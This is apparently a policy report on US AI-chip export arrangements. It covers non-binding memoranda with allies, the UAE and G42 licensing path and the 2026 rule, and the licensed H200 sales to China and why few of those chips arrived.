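A buyer's government could claim a right to chips only if the United States had accepted a legal duty to supply them or to let companies supply them. To be useful in practice, the duty would also need a standard for compliance, such as a quantity or a deadline.

In the British and Japanese memoranda, the governments expressly ruled out legal obligations. Cooperation under them is also subject to national law, which on the American side includes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore apply its usual licensing rules without departing from either memorandum.

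The EU passage comes closer because it describes something the United States will do in return for EU action. But the United States promises only to try, and it can judge for itself whether European security rules are good enough. The Saudi approvals did follow the partnership, but the Commerce Department granted them in a separate decision, and BIS can revoke an export licence without notice.

Armenia is a more encouraging example of a political commitment. In 2025 it signed a memorandum with the United States that included an aim to assess whether Armenia could get better treatment under US export controls. That November the US government approved exports of Nvidia chips to Firebird, an AI start-up building a 100-megawatt data centre in the country, as Armenpress' *Armenian Prime Minister thanks Trump for greenlighting Nvidia exports for major project* reports. The memorandum may have helped,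 but it is hard to say how much because Armenia's prime minister had also raised the matter with Trump in person, which few buyers can do.

### How the United States paused the UK deal

The United States suspended the UK technology deal three months after signing it. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on 16 December 2025 that he hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress" in implementing its commitments under the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade deal the two countries had reached in May. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reports that American officials were frustrated with British digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods, although the technology memorandum does not mention food or industrial goods.

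Kratsios cited Section III, under which the memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress being made" on the trade deal. The United States took the position that this condition for cooperation was unmet. The same section lets either government end the arrangement, normally with 180 days' notice, but the United States did not have to give notice because it was not ending the arrangement.

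The wording allowed this because it does not say which country has to make the progress, how much is enough or who decides. Kratsios held Britain responsible for making it. The trade deal could not settle the question either, because both governments had recognised that it was not legally binding (White House, 2025). Britain could object, but it had no tribunal to take the dispute to.

Japan's memorandum took effect when it was signed and contains no link to a trade deal. At least on paper, this would make it harder for the United States to pause cooperation on the same grounds. The United States could still stop cooperating without breaking a legal duty.

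Work on the British deal restarted slowly and in part:

- In January 2026 the two governments reopened cooperation on civil nuclear energy, according to a letter from the UK trade minister, Chris Bryant, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026).
- In February officials were discussing nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, as Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* relates.
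- In May Bryant wrote that the ministerial working group, which the memorandum had planned for its first six months of operation, would meet only when cooperation resumed in full.
- Later in May a member of Parliament asked about progress in setting up the group. The science department's answer of 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentions continuing ministerial talks but not the group.

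Meanwhile, the trade dispute grew. In August the Trump administration threatened Britain with a 100% tariff over its digital services tax, and Britain signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, so it falls heavily on American companies. In late October Kirkwood still described the technology deal as partly revived, with the disagreements over the tax and online safety unresolved.

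The pause probably did little direct damage to Britain's chip supply. British buyers generally needed no US licence before the deal, and the pause did not introduce a licence requirement. A country that does need licences would be more exposed, because the United States could delay its applications during a similar dispute without formally suspending anything.

### Why the United States keeps these texts non-binding

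The United States' official reason for using non-binding texts is convenience. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, it praised their "flexibility" and "minimal procedural or other requirements", as the Congressional Research Service reports. The President does not need a Senate vote for them. The State Department had relied solely on the President's constitutional authority over foreign affairs for every such text whose legal basis it had published by July 2026.

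Officials also have a security reason to avoid firm promises. If chips sold to a partner started turning up in China, BIS would want to stop the next shipment at once. If the United States had made a binding promise to supply a fixed number, stopping the shipment could breach international law unless the agreement included a security exception. A broad exception would leave the buyer with much of the uncertainty it wanted to remove.

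Another reason to avoid binding commitments is bargaining power, which is harder to defend to allies. A binding supply agreement would have left the United States much less scope to hold back cooperation on AI while it argued with Britain about food and taxes. The flexibility also has some value for Britain, which could keep its digital services tax without breaching the technology deal. It might have had to give up the tax to get a firmer deal.

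The freedom is uneven, however, because the United States can enforce a buyer's promises by other means. South Korea agreed in a separate memorandum to invest $350 billion in projects that Washington selects, with 90% of the returns going to the United States once the projects break even. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) explains that the memorandum is not a treaty, but the threat of higher tariffs backs it. South Korea would find it much harder to put similar pressure on Washington over a late chip shipment, because it depends on the American market to sell its cars and on American companies for most of its AI processors.

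## What happened between the UAE's 2025 agreement and the arrival of its chips?

The UAE now has broader access to American AI chips than any other Gulf state. It signed an AI agreement with the United States on 15 May 2025 and announced the first delivery of chips almost a year later, on 8 May 2026. In between, American officials decided which companies could receive chips, under what security terms and in return for how much investment.

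### The 500,000 chips

The best-known number in the deal comes from anonymous officials. Two days before the signing, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, as Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) relates. Two sources gave Reuters the same figure, in a report that Malay Mail (2025) carried. They described a draft that could still change:

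- G42 would get 100,000 chips a year. American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the other 400,000.
- For every data centre G42 built at home, it would have to build a similar one in the United States.
- A working group would decide later which chips counted as advanced and what security they required.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, the movement of chips to unapproved recipients or places. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned greater access to chips in their announcements.

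The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described where many of the chips would go. G42 would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with American partners for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI.

The press reports are good evidence of what the negotiators discussed, but they don't show that the United States promised 500,000 chips. Even with every licence, the UAE could not have used that many at first, because many of them would have had to wait for buildings and electricity. A GB300, Nvidia's leading chip in late 2025, draws up to about 1,400 watts, so 500,000 of them would draw about 0.7 gigawatts, or about 1.4 gigawatts after the usual doubling for the rest of the data centre. The whole Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre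 capacity, according to figures in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

### American companies got the first licences

The first obstacle was getting export licences. Months after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had still not issued any, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

Microsoft was the first company to get such a licence from the Trump administration, in September 2025. Microsoft (2025) said the licences covered GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but did not explain the conversion. A GB300 does roughly eight times as many 16-bit operations a second as an A100, so the licences probably covered about 7,500 actual chips. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, under licences from the Biden administration.

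In October, Bloomberg reported that the United States had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, including Oracle. G42 got none. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), which carries the report, suggests two reasons for the delay.

Investment was one issue. Under the agreement, the UAE was to match the value of the chips dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. It had already pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years but had not divided that into projects, which may have made it hard to match investments to a particular shipment. A US official said the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. The timing of further licences would also depend partly on the UAE's investment plans.

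The other was security. Some American officials thought the May agreement's conditions were not detailed enough for chips going to a country with close ties to Beijing. A few weeks after the signing, Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company operated the data centre and the cloud service. Microsoft and Oracle fitted that description better than G42.

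The evidence for this stage is fairly strong. Microsoft confirmed its own licences, although the account of the investment condition comes from unnamed officials. The licences meant Emirati customers could rent more computing power in their own country, but American companies would own the chips and choose the customers.

### G42's approval and its security conditions

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, although BIS had not yet settled the security requirements with the company. The next day, G42 (2025) announced that it was moving from planning to deployment and that the chips would operate in a "Regulated Technology Environment" approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Perhaps BIS had accepted the general design and was still working on the details.

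The RTE is a set of controls on the people and systems around the chips. G42 screens staff, restricts who can enter the site or log in, monitors and records activity, and keeps regulated systems separate from others, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips*. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* adds that the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures.

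In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a second layer of checks, which it said would verify where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that it was a voluntary pilot and would give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). At that point, G42 had announced only that it intended to build the system.

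Most of the public detail about these controls comes from G42 itself, so outsiders have little way to judge whether they work. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested publicising the Commerce Department's requirements as part of a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf.

### The first delivery

The UAE's ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* gives neither the quantity nor the recipient. The recipient was probably G42, because Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) links the delivery to the November approval and the RTE. These can't have been the first advanced chips in the country, since Microsoft had already been using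 H100s and H200s there.

It is less clear why delivery took almost six months after G42's approval. The security talks may have continued into 2026, and Nvidia's manufacturer had little spare capacity. The site may not have been ready either. Al Otaiba said the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". The region was also at war. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

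| | American companies in the UAE | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plan, May 2025 | 400,000 chips a year | 100,000 chips a year |
| Known licences, September to November 2025 | Microsoft: about 7,500 GB300s (estimate). Oracle and others: part of an approval worth several billion dollars | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Known deliveries | Microsoft: 21,500 A100 equivalents, under Biden-era licences | Probably the batch announced in May 2026, size unknown |

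G42's approval therefore covered 35% of one year's reported share. The American companies' total is harder to estimate. Business Recorder estimated that 35,000 chips cost about $1 billion. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 105,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the American companies' reported annual share. The true number could be lower, because complete servers cost more than chips alone. Nobody has published enough about deliveries to show what proportion of the licensed chips has arrived.

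### The July 2026 rule

BIS made most of these licences unnecessary on 10 July 2026. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, removed the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, which includes many close US allies.

That change alone would have allowed chip sales to most buyers in the UAE without a licence, because BIS was then enforcing its chip licence requirement mainly for the country groups the UAE was leaving and for stricter groups. BIS therefore wrote a separate licence requirement for the UAE and exempted the recipients on a new list.

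| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
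| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Yes | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Microsoft, for example, could not use its listing to order chips for a Dubai bank to run in the bank's own data centre. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) also warn in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that listing does not override the separate controls on dangerous end uses and end users. An unlisted company can ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

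The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so G42's ceiling of 35,000 no longer restricts new orders. The rule also does not mention the RTE. Conditions normally come with a licence, so without one it is harder to tell which security duties G42 still has to meet. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, dismissed some commentary on the rule as inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security.

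For the listed companies, the main remaining obstacles are supply, construction and the war. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, with air defences and some facilities underground. The National notes that the first phase is going ahead but that its progress is unclear. Splitting up the campus makes it more expensive to build and can slow large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

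### Will G42 have to become American?

In the rule's introduction, BIS explains that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Under the regulation itself, however, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no mention of whether the companies have become American. Read strictly, this means G42 would need notice from BIS to keep its approval even if it had become a U.S. company.

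BIS did not define "US company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists other possibilities: incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but G42 has not announced a plan.

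A sale to an American buyer would damage part of G42's business. G42 offers governments "sovereign AI", computing power that they can use while keeping legal and political control. American law enforcement can use a warrant to reach data that US companies hold anywhere in the world, so G42 would find sovereign AI much harder to sell if it became a US company.

June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its current status than to restructure G42. Abu Dhabi has some leverage because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own stakes in G42, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But the deadline gives Washington leverage too, and a renewal could become part of wider talks about the $1.4 trillion investment pledge. A lender financing a data centre that will take years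 to fill would probably worry about an approval that lasted 270 days.

### Criticism of the deal

The most persistent objection is that China could benefit. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the UAE, and a source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers had sent AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that after the July rule, critics also feared that Chinese customers could rent the computing power.

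The administration replied that refusing to sell would help China more than selling would. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's policy had pushed countries towards China. He had also said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. BIS said in July that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to prevent diversion.

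American ownership reduces the risk for most of the chips, but it does less to reduce the risk for G42's own. Sacks's argument about Chinese competition was also weaker than he suggested. Huawei had offered customers in the UAE only a few thousand older chips, plus remote access to better ones in China, which some Trump officials took as a sign that it could not compete on a large scale.

Other critics see the July rule as a reward for help in the war with Iran. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that the approval came after the UAE had actively assisted the American campaign. BIS itself cited the UAE's "key role" in the operation among its reasons, along with trade, investment and Emirati export controls. The war may explain July's generous terms, but it can't explain the whole deal, since G42's first approval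 came months before the March strikes.

The chip approvals may also involve a conflict of interest. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the approvals but have not shown that it did. The administration did not address the question in its published reasons for the July rule. The lawmakers promised to investigate if their party won Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January, three months before the approval for G42 and Core42 expires.

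## Why did so few of the chips approved for China arrive?

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. Until then, the best chip Nvidia could sell there was the much weaker H20. Trump said the sales would help keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. By mid-May 2026 BIS had licensed almost 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers. The only sizeable deliveries the press had reported by August totalled about 20,000 chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

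### What the January 2026 rule required

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 by allowing case-by-case review of some chips for China and Macau. A chip qualifies only if it is already on sale in the United States and its total processing performance (TPP) is less than 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, must also be less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

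The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and barely qualifies, so BIS probably set the ceiling with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

The seller also has to show that its exports will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is harder to promise for newly made H200s than for chips already in a warehouse, because TSMC makes H200s on production lines closely related to those for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

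BIS caps the volume of chips for China and Macau at half of American purchases for domestic use. The rule's introduction measures this volume in shipments, while the regulation itself uses total TPP, but both give the same limit for a single model of chip. The count starts when the chip first went on sale in the United States, so a model that has sold well for years has a larger allowance than a new one.

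Most of the remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no such user will get remote access. The Chinese buyer must describe its site security and how it screens its own customers. If it rents out the chips, BIS wants a list of the intended users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. The seller must also verify that these users will not pass on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this condition would stop a developer from publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s, and Chinese developers often publish their models.

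Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial interest in the sale. BIS allows it to test a representative sample, although some press accounts describe an inspection of each chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the seller then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

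A seller that meets all these conditions still has no right to a licence. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China and for chips shipped to China from outside the United States.

### How the United States collects the 25%

The government collects the 25%, which BIS's rule does not mention, as an import duty. It can do this because the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that a chip made abroad cannot benefit from the new policy unless the seller first imports it and pays the duty.

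Trump imposed the duty on 14 January in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The duty is 25% on certain advanced chips, with exemptions for chips used in American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and several other domestic uses. An H200 that enters the United States only for testing qualifies for none of these exemptions. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

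The arrangement probably avoids a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, but a duty on chips arriving from Taiwan is formally neither an export tax nor an application fee. The proclamation is still an odd use of the 1962 law it rests on, which is aimed at imports that threaten national security, because these chips are imported only to be re-exported.

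US customs charges a 25% duty on the value of the chips when they enter the United States, so the importer owes it even if the Chinese customer never takes delivery. News reports usually describe this payment as a share of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

### Which chips BIS approved

Nvidia disclosed its first licence in late February. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that it covered a small number of H200s, subject to inspection and the duty. The overall numbers stayed secret until 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's licensing data. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history.

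Sellers had asked to export 3,444,160 AI chips to China since December 2025. BIS had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May 2026, or about 26%. Some applications for the other 2.56 million may still have been pending, so BIS had not necessarily refused them all.

Of the approved chips, 272,000 were for four companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military. The Pentagon added three of the four to the list only after BIS had approved the sales, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

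| Company | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |

Together the four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, but Tencent alone accounts for 17%. The later listings were not a complete surprise, because the Pentagon takes part in reviewing licences for AI chips and had briefly added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February before withdrawing that version of the list. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not ban exports. The January rule relies on a separate definition of a "military end user".

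BIS approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD had requested, but only 8% of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals for Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also lists approvals for AMD to sell about the same number each to subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, and to the ride-hailing company Didi. The repeated figure looks like a limit on how many chips one seller could supply to one customer, though BIS has not published such a limit. The documents listed these orders as "not shipped".

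### How many chips arrived

Around ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, the first sizeable deliveries to be reported.

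Published percentages for these deliveries can mislead. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* puts the two deliveries at roughly 2.5% of the 400,000 or more chips that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy. But 2.5% of 400,000 is 10,000 chips, which covers only one of them.

| Basis for comparison | Chips | The 20,000 delivered, as a share |
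|---|---|---|
| All chips requested | 3,444,160 | 0.6% |
| All chips BIS had approved by 11 May | 879,868 | 2.3% |
| Tom's Hardware's total for three companies | 400,000 | 5% |
| Nvidia's licences for ByteDance and Tencent | about 150,000 | 13% |

More chips arrived after August. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and that small quantities had come through intermediaries. If five companies had each obtained that many, they would have had about 50,000 chips in total, less than 6% of the number approved.

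Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat higher number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9% of the approvals. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, not just the H200. Some of the chips may also have gone no further than Hong Kong.

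### Beijing's own approvals

A Chinese company needs its own government's permission, as well as a US licence, to buy H200s. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares this to BIS's case-by-case review and reports that the NDRC sets its own quantity limits and conditions on location.

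Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s the companies expected to need and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every Nvidia order, as The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025) reports. Commentators in China disagreed about whether China should buy H200s to speed up AI development or reject them and build up a domestic supply (Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* summarises both cases).

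For months, buyers found it hard to tell what Beijing had decided. In March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had clearance from both governments. According to *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs*, a source at a Chinese company said Nvidia had told them they could place orders, but the source did not know whether Beijing had given final approval. By July officials were reportedly telling companies they could buy limited quantities to train models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed.

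Beijing also restricted where the chips could go. According to the Financial Times report, it wanted companies to keep most of them outside the mainland and said they could use them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Hong Kong has too little data-centre capacity to host them. Tom's Hardware calculates that an eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts. The city's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, much of it presumably in use, and a large new cluster will not open until 2029.

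CNA cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. Running them would take about 750 megawatts, more than the city's entire data-centre capacity. It is unclear who owned them, but most probably still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, because at the assumed price of $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales to China.

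Chinese companies still wanted the chips. At the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was limiting purchases to keep customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. It let some H200s in because these chipmakers could not yet supply enough chips for training. According to a leaked transcript that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and was allocated 16,000.

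### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licences did not oblige Nvidia to ship, so Chinese companies with approval from both governments could do little about the halt.

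Nvidia was under political pressure at the time. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the same day as the halt. Dilin Wu, an analyst at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought the company was trying to reassure regulators. The business was also easy to give up, since licensed sales to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue and customers elsewhere were waiting for its newer chips.

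### Washington, Beijing, Nvidia or the factories?

The US government caused most of the delay before May. More than two months passed between Trump's announcement and the first licence Nvidia disclosed, and the company says the whole review took more than half a year. BIS also left about 74% of the requested chips unapproved. The duty raised the cost of each sale, but it can hardly have deterred many buyers if they were paying triple the earlier price on the unofficial market.

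After May, Beijing was the main obstacle. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, but several reports give the same account, and the large stock of unsold chips is consistent with it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's decision therefore explains very little of the shortfall up to November. It matters more for the future, because the chips in Hong Kong might now stay there even if Beijing approved every order.

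Factory capacity seems to have mattered least. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February, and to take orders for new production capacity in the spring. It halted production of the chip because of American and Chinese regulatory hurdles, and was restarting it in March. By August it had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. That was 25 times the number ByteDance and Tencent had received. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips and Beijing had let them in, factory capacity would probably have become the main constraint, especially because the January rule protected American customers' share of the output.

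### Should the United States have licensed these sales?

Supporters of the sales wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American chips that were a generation or more behind the best. Kessler said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, a ban gives Huawei a captive market and the revenue to improve its chips. The White House also wanted to remain free to bargain. David Sacks, its AI adviser, opposed a bill by Mast that would require licences for advanced chips, ban the most powerful ones from countries of concern and let Congress block individual licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January.

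John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, disputed the premise that Huawei was catching up. He wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would probably be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories. He also argued that total computing power matters more than the speed of each chip, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. If so, the H200's age does little to reduce the risk when BIS licenses hundreds of thousands of them.

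Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, warned of the military risk, citing a Justice Department description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications". After Mast released the data, the former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list, and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

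So far, events have not supported the argument that American chip sales would weaken Chinese chipmakers. Those sales could take customers from Huawei only if Beijing allowed it, and Beijing used its approvals to prevent that. In December 2025, TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies would supply about half of China's high-end AI chips in 2026. By August, it had raised that forecast to nearly 90%.

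The large transfer of computing power that critics feared has not happened either, but BIS deserves little of the credit. It approved 879,868 chips, which together would have had more than half the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even the small deliveries were useful to China because Beijing directed them to training, where Chinese chips were weakest.

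## What can a chip maker or cloud company refuse or cut off?

Nvidia could stop shipping H200s to China because an export licence allows a company to ship but does not oblige it to. Any obligation to ship has to come from the sales contract. Contracts for large chip orders are private, but several suppliers publish the standard terms they use when a buyer has not negotiated its own. Sandisk's *Terms and Conditions of Sale (Commercial)* (2026), for example, apply only "in the absence of a written agreement" with the buyer. A government or a large cloud company can often negotiate better terms, while a small buyer usually has to accept the seller's.

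### Who has to get the licence?

Many contracts make a sale "subject to export licence", which means the seller has to deliver only if the government allows it. The phrase does not specify who must apply for the licence or what happens to money the buyer has already paid. Some clauses give the seller more freedom. A sample clause in Law Insider, a library of contract texts, lets the seller cancel any order "without liability" if the seller determines that delivery would break the law, so it would not have to wait for an official refusal.

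In *Pound v Hardy* (1956), a case about Portuguese turpentine, the House of Lords declined to lay down a general rule on who must apply for an export licence. It put the task on the seller's side because only the seller's Portuguese supplier could apply. The same reasoning would put the task on the seller of an American chip, who normally applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

A seller can also owe damages for failing to get an export licence if it promised to obtain one. In *Peter Cassidy Seed v Osuustukkukauppa* (1957), a Finnish company agreed to send ants' eggs to an English buyer as soon as it had an export licence, which it described as a formality. It never got the licence, and the judge held that it owed the buyer damages because it had promised outright to obtain one. If the contract had said "subject to licence", the company would probably have had to make only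 reasonable efforts to get it.

The House of Lords ruled on deposits in *Fibrosa* (1942). A Polish company had paid a manufacturer in Leeds £1,000 towards textile machines before the German occupation of Poland made delivery illegal. Neither side was at fault, but the court held that the manufacturer had to return the money because the buyer had received nothing for it. A 1943 statute then let sellers keep part of a deposit to cover their expenses.

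These cases are only a guide for chip buyers, because most American suppliers choose the law of a US state to govern their contracts, and a contract can override the courts' default rules.

### What suppliers' standard terms allow

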